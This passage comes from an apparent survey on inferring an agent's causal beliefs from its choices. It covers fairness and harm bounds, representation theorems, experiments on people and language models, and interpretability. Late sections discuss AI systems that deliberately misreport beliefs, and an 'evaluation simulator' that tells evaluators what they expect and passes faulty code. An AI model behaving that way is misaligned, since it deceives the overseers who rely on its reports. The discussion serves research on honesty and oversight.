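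Suppose a treatment works for 70 per cent of women. A grounded system must believe this figure, but it could believe that all of these patients would have recovered if they had been men, or that none would. The gap can therefore be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Bellot and colleagues prove that the range has a width of 1 whatever the record contains. The range always includes zero, so the observer can never conclude that the system believes it is being unfair. One end is always at least 0.5 from zero, so the observer can't conclude that the system believes it is nearly fair either.

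This ignorance comes more from a missing experiment than from the counterfactual itself. Suppose half the patients are women, the treatment works for 70 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men, and the system knows nothing else about them. If the observer also knew that the system would expect a success rate of 55 per cent if everybody were a man, the observer could calculate the gap. The actual men account for 30 of the 55 points. The other 25 come from the women, so the system expects that the treatment would work for half of them if they were men. The gap is then 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. Nobody can run this experiment by changing patients' sex, but an employer could run it by changing the names on job applications. With more than two groups, the experimenter would have to check each person's original group before changing it.

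Bellot and colleagues also consider direct discrimination, the gap between the results of setting the attribute to each value while holding everything else fixed. They prove that the record does narrow the possible range of this gap, which would otherwise run from −1 to 1. In the same example, the range is −0.55 to 0.45. But their formula implies that the range always includes zero and is never narrower than 1. Each patient's record shows the outcome for one sex only, so the system could always believe that the other sex would have made no difference.

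### Beliefs about harm

Bellot and colleagues use an account of harm in which a decision harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. They compare the decision with a baseline, such as the standard treatment, and count each outcome as a success or a failure. The expected harm is the probability that the decision fails and the baseline would have succeeded.

Let b be the success rate under the baseline and d the success rate under the decision. The limits on harm follow directly from the definition:

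- Harm requires the baseline to succeed, so it can't be more likely than b. It also requires the decision to fail, so it can't be more likely than 1 − d.
- Harm equals b minus the probability that both would succeed. That probability is at most d, so harm is at least b − d. It also can't be negative.

Therefore

max(0, b − d) ≤ harm ≤ min(b, 1 − d)

and some model that fits the record reaches each end. If a new drug cures 90 per cent of patients and the standard one 80 per cent, a grounded system must believe that the new drug harms between 0 and 10 per cent of them.

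The theorem in Bellot and colleagues' preprint gives different limits, max(0, b + d − 1) and min(b, d), which are wrong. The proof reduces harm to the right probability but then gives the limits for the probability that both treatments succeed. For the two drugs, these limits would put the probability of harm between 70 and 80 per cent. If both treatments always worked, they would put it at 100 per cent, although nobody could be harmed. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 still gives the upper limit as min(b, d), which is zero when the baseline always works and the decision never does, even though the decision then harms everybody. The paper's broader conclusion, that behaviour constrains a system's beliefs about harm, holds with the right limits.

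Let X = 0 be the baseline and X = 1 the decision. Both success rates are one half, so the probability of harm must be between 0 and 0.5. Hana thinks setting X to 1 never does harm, which puts the probability at 0. Ivo thinks it does harm whenever U is 1, which is half the time, so he puts it at 0.5.

This is the widest range that any pair of success rates can leave. The width is the smallest of b, d, 1 − b and 1 − d, so it is zero if either option always works or never does. The ambiguity can also arise when the two rates differ. If the baseline works 60 per cent of the time and the decision 40 per cent, everyone can agree that the baseline is better but disagree about whether the decision harms 20 per cent of people or 60 per cent.

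### Options that depend on the hidden factor

Halpern and Piermont seem to get around all this. When their uniqueness theorem applies, an agent's preferences reveal what it thinks each intervention would do in each single case. An observer with their list of options could offer Hana and Ivo this one:

if U = 1, set X to 0, otherwise set X to 1

Ivo thinks this would always light the lamp, so it is worth 1 to him. It is worth 0.5 to Hana, like everything else. Halpern and Piermont note that the usual formal language for causal models includes only endogenous variables. They add exogenous variables because their purposes require them.

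Their theorem is consistent with the others because the agents in those theorems have to choose without knowing the hidden factor, U. The theorems differ in whether an option may refer to U. If it may, a belief about what would have happened in a single case affects how much the option is worth. Otherwise, only averages over U affect choices.

An option can sometimes use the hidden factor without naming it. Since the agent carries out a test before intervening, the observer could also offer "if the lamp is dark, flip the hall switch", which is again worth 1 to Ivo and 0.5 to Hana. With a real lamp, anybody could do this by looking into the cellar first, because the cellar switch stays where it is. An analyst who listed the lamp before the flip and the lamp after it as two variables would treat Ivo's belief as an ordinary prediction about an intervention. But a doctor can't try a second treatment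 on a patient who has died under the first.

Even a poor clue to the hidden factor helps. Suppose a meter in the hall shows the position of the cellar switch correctly 80 per cent of the time. Ivo would consult it and light the lamp 80 per cent of the time, while Hana would ignore it. Once the observer knows each agent's probabilities for each reading, the harm limits apply to the two readings separately. Here are the results for setting X to 1:

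| Meter shows | Hana's success rates, X = 0 and X = 1 | Harm, Hana | Ivo's success rates, X = 0 and X = 1 | Harm, Ivo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1 | 80% and 80% | 0 to 20% | 80% and 20% | 60 to 80% |
| U = 0 | 20% and 20% | 0 to 20% | 20% and 80% | 0 to 20% |
| average | 50% and 50% | 0 to 20% | 50% and 50% | 30 to 50% |

The ranges no longer overlap, although neither has shrunk to a single number.

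Even with conditional options, Ivo's preferences reveal in which cases the hall switch does harm but not how common those cases are, because Halpern and Piermont's ranking doesn't fix the probabilities over contexts. The rescaling that left Ada's ranking unchanged could raise Ivo's probability that U is 1 to 80 per cent, and he would then believe that setting X to 1 does harm 80 per cent of the time instead of 50.

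### Agents who care about what would have happened

Hana and Ivo have cared only about whether the lamp is lit. An agent might also care about the comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Its expected utility for an action a would then be

EU(a) = Σ_c P(c) · u(x(a, c), x(a₀, c))

where a₀ is the baseline action. The utility depends on two results in the same context, so the formula uses exactly the information that averages leave out.

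Suppose Hana and Ivo both dislike doing harm, so each loses an extra 0.2 whenever the lamp is dark but would have been lit with X at 0. For Ivo, setting X to 1 is now worth 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, so he would give up as much as 0.1 to leave the switch at 0. Hana remains indifferent because she thinks the switch can't do any harm. A choice between the two settings, made with no information about U, now reveals a belief about what would have happened.

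However, it reveals only the product of the dislike and the believed chance of harm. An agent who loses 0.4 from each harm and expects to cause harm in a quarter of cases would make the same choice as Ivo. Hana would too if she had no views about harm but lost 0.1 from the nuisance of having the switch at 1. The observer could try to measure the dislike separately, in a case where the chance of harm isn't in doubt. For example, if a lamp is certain to be lit and pressing a button is certain to darken it, Ivo would give up 1.2 to stop somebody making him press the button, 1 for the light and 0.2 for the harm. This works only if he minds causing harm equally in both situations.

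Remorse, the bad feeling of finding out that another choice would have been better, is less revealing. (It differs from "regret", which has so far meant lost expected utility.) Suppose remorse lowers Ivo's utility by 0.2 whenever he feels it. Each setting of the switch leaves the lamp dark half the time, and he thinks the other setting would then have lit it, so both are worth 0.4 to him. He is therefore indifferent between them, as Hana is. Their choices differ only if they can decline to set the switch. If each were offered a certain 0.45 not to choose, Ivo would accept and Hana wouldn't, assuming that not choosing spares him the remorse.

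Blame depends on what other people conclude. Suppose a court will make a doctor pay damages if it finds that the standard treatment would have saved her patient. Her choices will reflect what she expects the court to find, and she may think the court will get it wrong. An observer who inferred from her caution that she believed her treatment was harmful could be badly mistaken.

Bets raise a similar problem, because somebody has to determine who won. In the cellar example, the observer can set X to 1 and sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the lamp is lit and the cellar switch is at 1. The ticket is worth 50 cents to Hana, if she is neutral about risk, and nothing to Ivo. Nobody has to look at the cellar switch until after the choice, whereas an option that depends on U requires somebody to look beforehand. If the hidden factor is a fact about a patient that nobody can ever measure, neither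 method works, and the observer can only ask the agent what it believes.

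## Whether a model fitted to choices is the model inside the agent

Two machines play the guessing game in which an observer announces a shift on Ada's panel and the player says whether the lamp is lit. The first machine stores Ada's graph and probabilities and calculates the chance that the lamp is lit each time. The second looks up the shift in a table, which an engineer filled in by copying the first machine's guesses. As long as the observer announces only shifts that are in the table, the two machines make the same guesses, so any method that uses only choices will attribute the same causal model to both.

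This could mean that each machine chooses as if it used the model, which is true of both, or that some part of the machine encodes the model and produces the choices, which is true only of the first.

### The as-if reading and the realist reading

The tradition that began with Savage claims only that agents choose as if they had a model. The proof of a representation theorem does not address what happens inside the agent. Schenone makes this explicit by defining what it means to act as if one variable causes another.

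That is often enough. Ada's three equations and three probabilities, together with her utility, determine her whole ranking of actions. A fitted model also works for agents that have no single place to store a belief. For example, a firm may respond to prices as if it had one model of its market, although each department knows only part of that market. The claim is also not trivial, because an agent's choices could violate the axioms.

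The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards something means assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. A chess player can predict that a program will protect its queen without knowing anything about its code. Dennett thought that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really has those beliefs, and there is no deeper fact to discover. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a recent version of this view from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who hold that good enough prediction is both necessary and sufficient for having a belief.

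Realists think that a belief is an internal state that represents something and helps to cause behaviour. Their best argument is that the two machines behave differently after a change the engineer didn't foresee. Suppose somebody forces the supply on and, with probability q, also forces the lamp off. With a bulb that works 90 per cent of the time, the first machine guesses "lit" until q reaches 44 per cent. If it learns that a new bulb works only 60 per cent of the time, it changes one number and switches at 17 per cent, and its guesses under every other shift adjust too. The second machine has no entry for the new bulb.

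Dennett could reply that this is also a difference in behaviour, so someone taking the intentional stance can detect it. That seems right, and it leaves the two readings disagreeing only about a table so complete that no test could find a gap in it. In practice, the question is whether the model will still predict the agent's choices in circumstances that weren't used to fit it.

A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting out of habit.

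### Which claim the theorems support

The theorems of Halpern and Piermont, Schenone, and Ellis and Thysen support only the claim that an agent chooses as if it used a causal model. A doctor who prescribes as if she multiplied frequencies along a graph may have reached her decisions in some other way.

Richens and Everitt's theorem, and the later results about agents that pursue many goals, establish the stronger claim that an agent whose choices reveal the environment's probabilities must contain that information in some form. But the second machine contains it too, since anyone could use the switching points in its table to work out the bulb's 90 per cent.

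The table's size is a reason to doubt that a real agent works this way. When each variable has only a few direct causes, a causal model is far smaller than such a table. An agent that answered correctly without room for so many entries would have to use the structure of the environment somehow. But this argument isn't part of the theorem, and the agent's compact representation might not be organised like the graph.

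Bellot and colleagues derive their bounds by assuming, without proof, that the agent has a model and will keep using it after the shift. If the agent's good decisions in the original environment came from a lookup table, an observer couldn't use the bounds to learn anything about its next decision. Lu and colleagues' rationalising models give reason for caution even about the claim that an agent acts as if it had a particular model, since the model may fit the agent's choices only because the observer mistook its failures for successes.

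### The analyst's choice of variables

Mia's employer sets her basic pay and her bonus separately, and her pension is a tenth of her basic pay. She knows all this. One analyst records her basic pay, total pay and pension. In his graph, basic pay affects the other two, and total pay has no effect on the pension. Another analyst records her bonus, total pay and pension, and uses the equation

pension = 0.1 × (total pay − bonus)

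so in her graph total pay does affect the pension.

If the employer raises Mia's basic pay by £500, the first analyst treats this as an intervention on basic pay and the second as an intervention on total pay, and both correctly predict that her pension will go up by £50. If the employer raises the bonus instead, the first treats this as an intervention on total pay and the second as an intervention on the bonus, and both correctly predict no change in the pension. Both models can therefore explain all her choices between the two kinds of rise equally well, but the analysts attribute different causal graphs to her. "Set total pay to £4,000" means changing the bonus in the first model and changing basic pay in the second.

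*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) argues that a causal model makes no testable predictions until somebody says which actions in the world count as which interventions. In the paper's dialogue, Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which both average 0, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will still average 0, whereas if B caused A, the average would rise to 2.5. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia tells him he must have intervened on A as well. He tries something else, and this time A doesn't change, so she says she was right.

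By her rule, an action counts as an intervention on B only if it leaves A alone, so no result could refute her. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under a rule like this, every model that fits the frequencies observed without intervention passes every experimental test. They also prove that any rule with four properties they consider desirable is circular in this way. They describe five rules that avoid the circularity, so a causal model can be testable, but only relative to a chosen rule. Scientists usually leave the rule to experimental protocols and background knowledge.

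This matters for theorems about preferences between interventions. Suppose an observer offers to force the indicator on, and Ada takes this to mean switching on the supply that feeds it. She would then pay for the offer, as Ben does, and the observer would attribute Ben's graph to her.

On the realist reading, the right variables are the ones the agent itself uses, though an observer still has to find out what they are. On the as-if reading, the question of which analyst has Mia's model may have no answer.

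### Experiments on people

The theorems are hard to apply to people. According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, the methods of Halpern and Piermont and of Schenone would require impractically many choices, while Ellis and Thysen's method assumes that people make no mistakes when they fit a model to data. All three methods also assume that people maximise expected utility, which people's choices generally contradict.

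Sandro Ambuehl and Jindi Huang got round this in 2025 by asking for beliefs directly. The survey describes their experiment but doesn't give the number of subjects. Each subject spent 100 rounds interacting with a system of three two-valued variables, and then stated a probability for the result of every intervention. The experimenters fitted each possible causal graph to the data, which gives one list of predicted answers per graph. They then looked for weights that would make an average of these lists match the subject's own:

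B = Σ_D q_D · P^D

Here B is the subject's list, P^D is the list that graph D implies, and q_D is the weight on that graph. If one graph has all the weight, the subject answers as if she had a single causal graph. Otherwise she answers as if she were unsure which graph is right.

Such a test can fail even though three variables allow 25 graphs, because the graphs' predictions overlap a good deal and obey strict rules. For example, someone who thinks that A affects Y only through X has to say that A makes no difference once somebody fixes X. Most conceivable lists are therefore far from any average of those predictions.

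The subjects' lists were about three times closer to the best average than random lists were. That is some evidence for the as-if claim, but a subject who ignored causes and repeated the frequencies she had seen might also have done better than random.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show which graphs a subject had in mind. Ambuehl and Huang acknowledge in the *Analysis Plan for “Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions”*, written for a later study, that different weights on the graphs can produce the same list. For example, if A and Y are unrelated in the data, a graph with only an arrow from A to Y makes the same predictions as a graph with no arrows, so any division of the weight between them fits equally well.

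Ambuehl and Huang also asked the subjects in their 2025 study to draw their causal beliefs as graphs. The listed probabilities predicted choices well, but the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the listed probabilities. This counts against the view that people have a causal graph in their heads and can report it. According to the survey, however, subjects may not read a diagram as an analyst does. They may not know that an arrow in a causal graph only allows a direct effect, while a missing arrow rules one out.

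People's explanations are no easier to interpret than their choices. In a 2024 study by Peter Andre and colleagues, two research assistants turned people's explanations of inflation into causal graphs. When one assistant drew a particular arrow, the other drew it 77 per cent of the time, but their whole graphs matched only 51 per cent of the time. When one assistant's graph included an indirect effect, the other produced the same graph 21 per cent of the time.

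Ambuehl and Huang (2026) designed a sharper test in *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, for which they planned to recruit 1,080 people online. In one task, A and Y both affect X, and A has no effect on Y. The screen shows A, then X, then Y, to suggest a chain in which A affects Y through X. In a matched task the chain is real, and the experimenters set its probabilities so that somebody who fits a chain to the data would get the same estimates from both tasks. If people interpret the data through the chain, they should behave the same way in both.

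### Experiments on language models

A researcher can ask a language model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that neither answer affects the other. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* to test whether the stated probability could be the belief behind the decision.

Suppose a model puts the chance of heart disease at 30 per cent for each of 100 patients, and diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If the 30 per cent reflects all the information the model has about each patient, the disease should be equally common among the 40 and the other 60. If 18 of the 40 are ill but only 12 of the 60, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probability doesn't include. The test doesn't require knowing the model's utility, but it assumes that the utility depends only on the decision and on whether the patient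 is ill. Without that assumption, any decisions could be explained by some utility.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each faced four diagnostic tasks with 200 cases, and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test, though most of the failures were fairly small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by 15 per cent on average for Llama, and by 5 or 6 per cent for the others.

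A second test checks whether a model moves towards actions that suit ill patients as its stated probability of illness rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, one clearly failed, and the other six were consistent with a weaker version of the condition.

Passing both tests would support only the as-if claim. Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions hold exactly when the decisions look like those of some roughly rational agent that believes the stated probabilities. They point out that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

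*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares reasons instead of probabilities. Models chose between two options with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high, and named the attribute that mattered most. A drug, for example, was rated for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Freedman and Toni fitted a weight for each attribute to choices in 400 problems and used the weights to predict choices in 100 new ones. Across eight model settings and three themes, 80.4 per cent of the predictions were correct. But the models named the attribute that contributed most according to the weights only 61 per cent of the time.

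Random guessing would account for a good part of that 61 per cent. The chosen option is better on at most three of the four attributes, so when the weights predict the model's choice, a model that named one of these attributes at random would agree with the weights at least a third of the time. But a mismatch doesn't prove that the model gave a false reason. If efficacy contributes 1.1 to the fitted preference and safety 1.0, a small error in the weights could reverse their order. Freedman and Toni treat the weights as a reconstruction, and use "superficial belief" for priorities that appear in the pattern of a model's choices but that the model can only partly report.

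Smolin and Wilder ask whether a single degree of belief per case can explain many different answers. They tested nine models on kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. In each domain they collected 16 answers about each of 500 cases, including probabilities, bets and yes-or-no decisions. They inferred the degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

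For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. This doesn't really conflict with Yamin and colleagues' results, because a probability can leave out a little of the information a model has and still predict most of its behaviour.

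The study's strongest evidence comes from predicting answers to new kinds of question. Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula to two ways of framing a decision and predicted answers under a third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted answers in a third. The predictions stayed accurate for capable models but were much worse for weaker ones. The weaker models also often demanded a higher probability before accepting a bet than before making an equivalent decision that didn't mention betting.

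A fitted belief may describe a model partway through a particular conversation better than the model in general. When Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came first.

None of these three studies recovers a causal graph. They test for a belief about one event or for a set of priorities. An agent could have either without any view about what causes what.

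### Looking inside the agent

Researchers who study the inside of a neural network often look for a circuit, a set of components that produces some behaviour, and describe it with a small causal model. Many use a criterion called causal abstraction, which requires that parts of the network correspond to variables in the causal model, and that changing one of those parts has the effect the model predicts for an intervention on the corresponding variable.

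Suppose a network plays Ada's guessing game, and one of its units is active exactly when the supply is on. If switching that unit off changes the network's guesses as do(S = 0) would change Ada's, the unit seems to represent the supply. Such evidence could distinguish agents that make the same choices. For example, Ada and Cal disagree about what powers the indicator, and networks with their beliefs might each have a unit that shows which belief the network has. But a network that only ever had to guess about the lamp might have no unit for the indicator.

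More than one explanation may also fit. The mains and the supply always agree unless somebody interferes, so in ordinary cases the unit could stand for either. Two units might also both carry the signal, and the network might guess "lit" if either is active. Each unit alone would then explain the guesses, and switching off just one would not change them.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines small networks trained on toy tasks, for which the researchers could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and one circuit could have several interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies the same question in pre-trained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

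That study also compares two ways of disabling a neuron. One sets its activity to zero, and the other replaces it with the neuron's activity on another input. The two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. The result depends on what counts as an intervention, as it did for Omar and Sofia.

According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), causal abstraction is necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. It also either holds or fails outright, while an explanation may be right about only part of what a network does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends looking for explanations that are simple as well as faithful, because a network is already a perfectly faithful causal model of itself. Preferring simple explanations makes sense if the aim is to understand the network, but when two explanations pass the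 same tests, the network doesn't necessarily use the simpler one.

So inspection can narrow the set of compatible models, but current methods don't reliably reduce it to one. The methods are also difficult to check. Testing a deception detector requires examples in which researchers already know what the system believed, and Smith and colleagues argue that what current language models believe is hard to establish and may not even have a definite answer.

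### What the result on latent knowledge proves

Another approach is to train the agent to report its beliefs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* for questions about latent variables, which the people asking can't observe. They call an answer honest if it is the value the agent's own causal model makes most probable, and truthful if it is correct.

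Suppose an engineer trains an AI system to judge whether code is correct, and all the engineer's labels are right. The system might learn to say whether the code is correct or to say what the engineer would think. Both policies earn full reward. Later the system sees code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest system would call the code faulty, but a system that learned to say what the engineer would think, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, would call it correct.

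Their impossibility theorem has three conditions:

- The training reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances.
- The training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training.

Under these conditions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, though the theorem doesn't give a probability for this. The result depends mostly on the third condition, because a method that favoured honest agents for another reason, such as their simplicity, would not meet it. The result also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the agent, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback.

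A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally under all shifts is an evaluation simulator. This result relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem, so it holds only for almost all environments, and only when the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. If the mistakes are random, training may still reward honesty.

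Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of those variables, and that the agent is right about whatever it observes. They also assume that the evaluator's model of the environment is correct. The assumption of shared variables excludes cases like Mia's, in which two accurate models use different ones. The questions can only be about the values of variables, so the theorems don't cover asking an agent for its causal graph.

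The honest system and the simulator may have the same causal model of the code, including the subtle fault, and differ only in what they are trying to do.

### Observations that would favour one reading

The as-if reading claims less than the realist one, so it survives any observation that supports realism. To do better, the realist reading has to make predictions of its own, and some of these could fail:

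| Observation | What it favours |
|---|---|
| One new fact immediately changes the agent's choices under many shifts, as the fitted model implies | the realist reading |
| Altering one internal part changes many different choices, as altering one belief would | the realist reading |
| The fitted model predicts choices well, but altering any internal part changes only a few unrelated ones | the as-if reading alone |
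| The fitted model predicts well in the circumstances used to fit it and fails outside them | the as-if reading alone, and only in those circumstances |
| The agent switches back and forth between two guesses as the probability of a forced change rises | neither |

Smolin and Wilder's predictions for new framings and domains come closest to the first row. The second row requires combining the two kinds of research, by recovering a causal model from an agent's choices and then looking for that model inside the agent. A network trained on Ada's guessing game would be a good place to start. An experimenter could recover the bulb's 90 per cent from the network's switching points, find the part of the network that seems to encode it, and change that part to 60 per cent. If the network has Ada's model inside it, the switching point with the supply forced on should move from 44 per cent to 17 per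 cent, and the guesses under every other shift that depends on the bulb should change to match.
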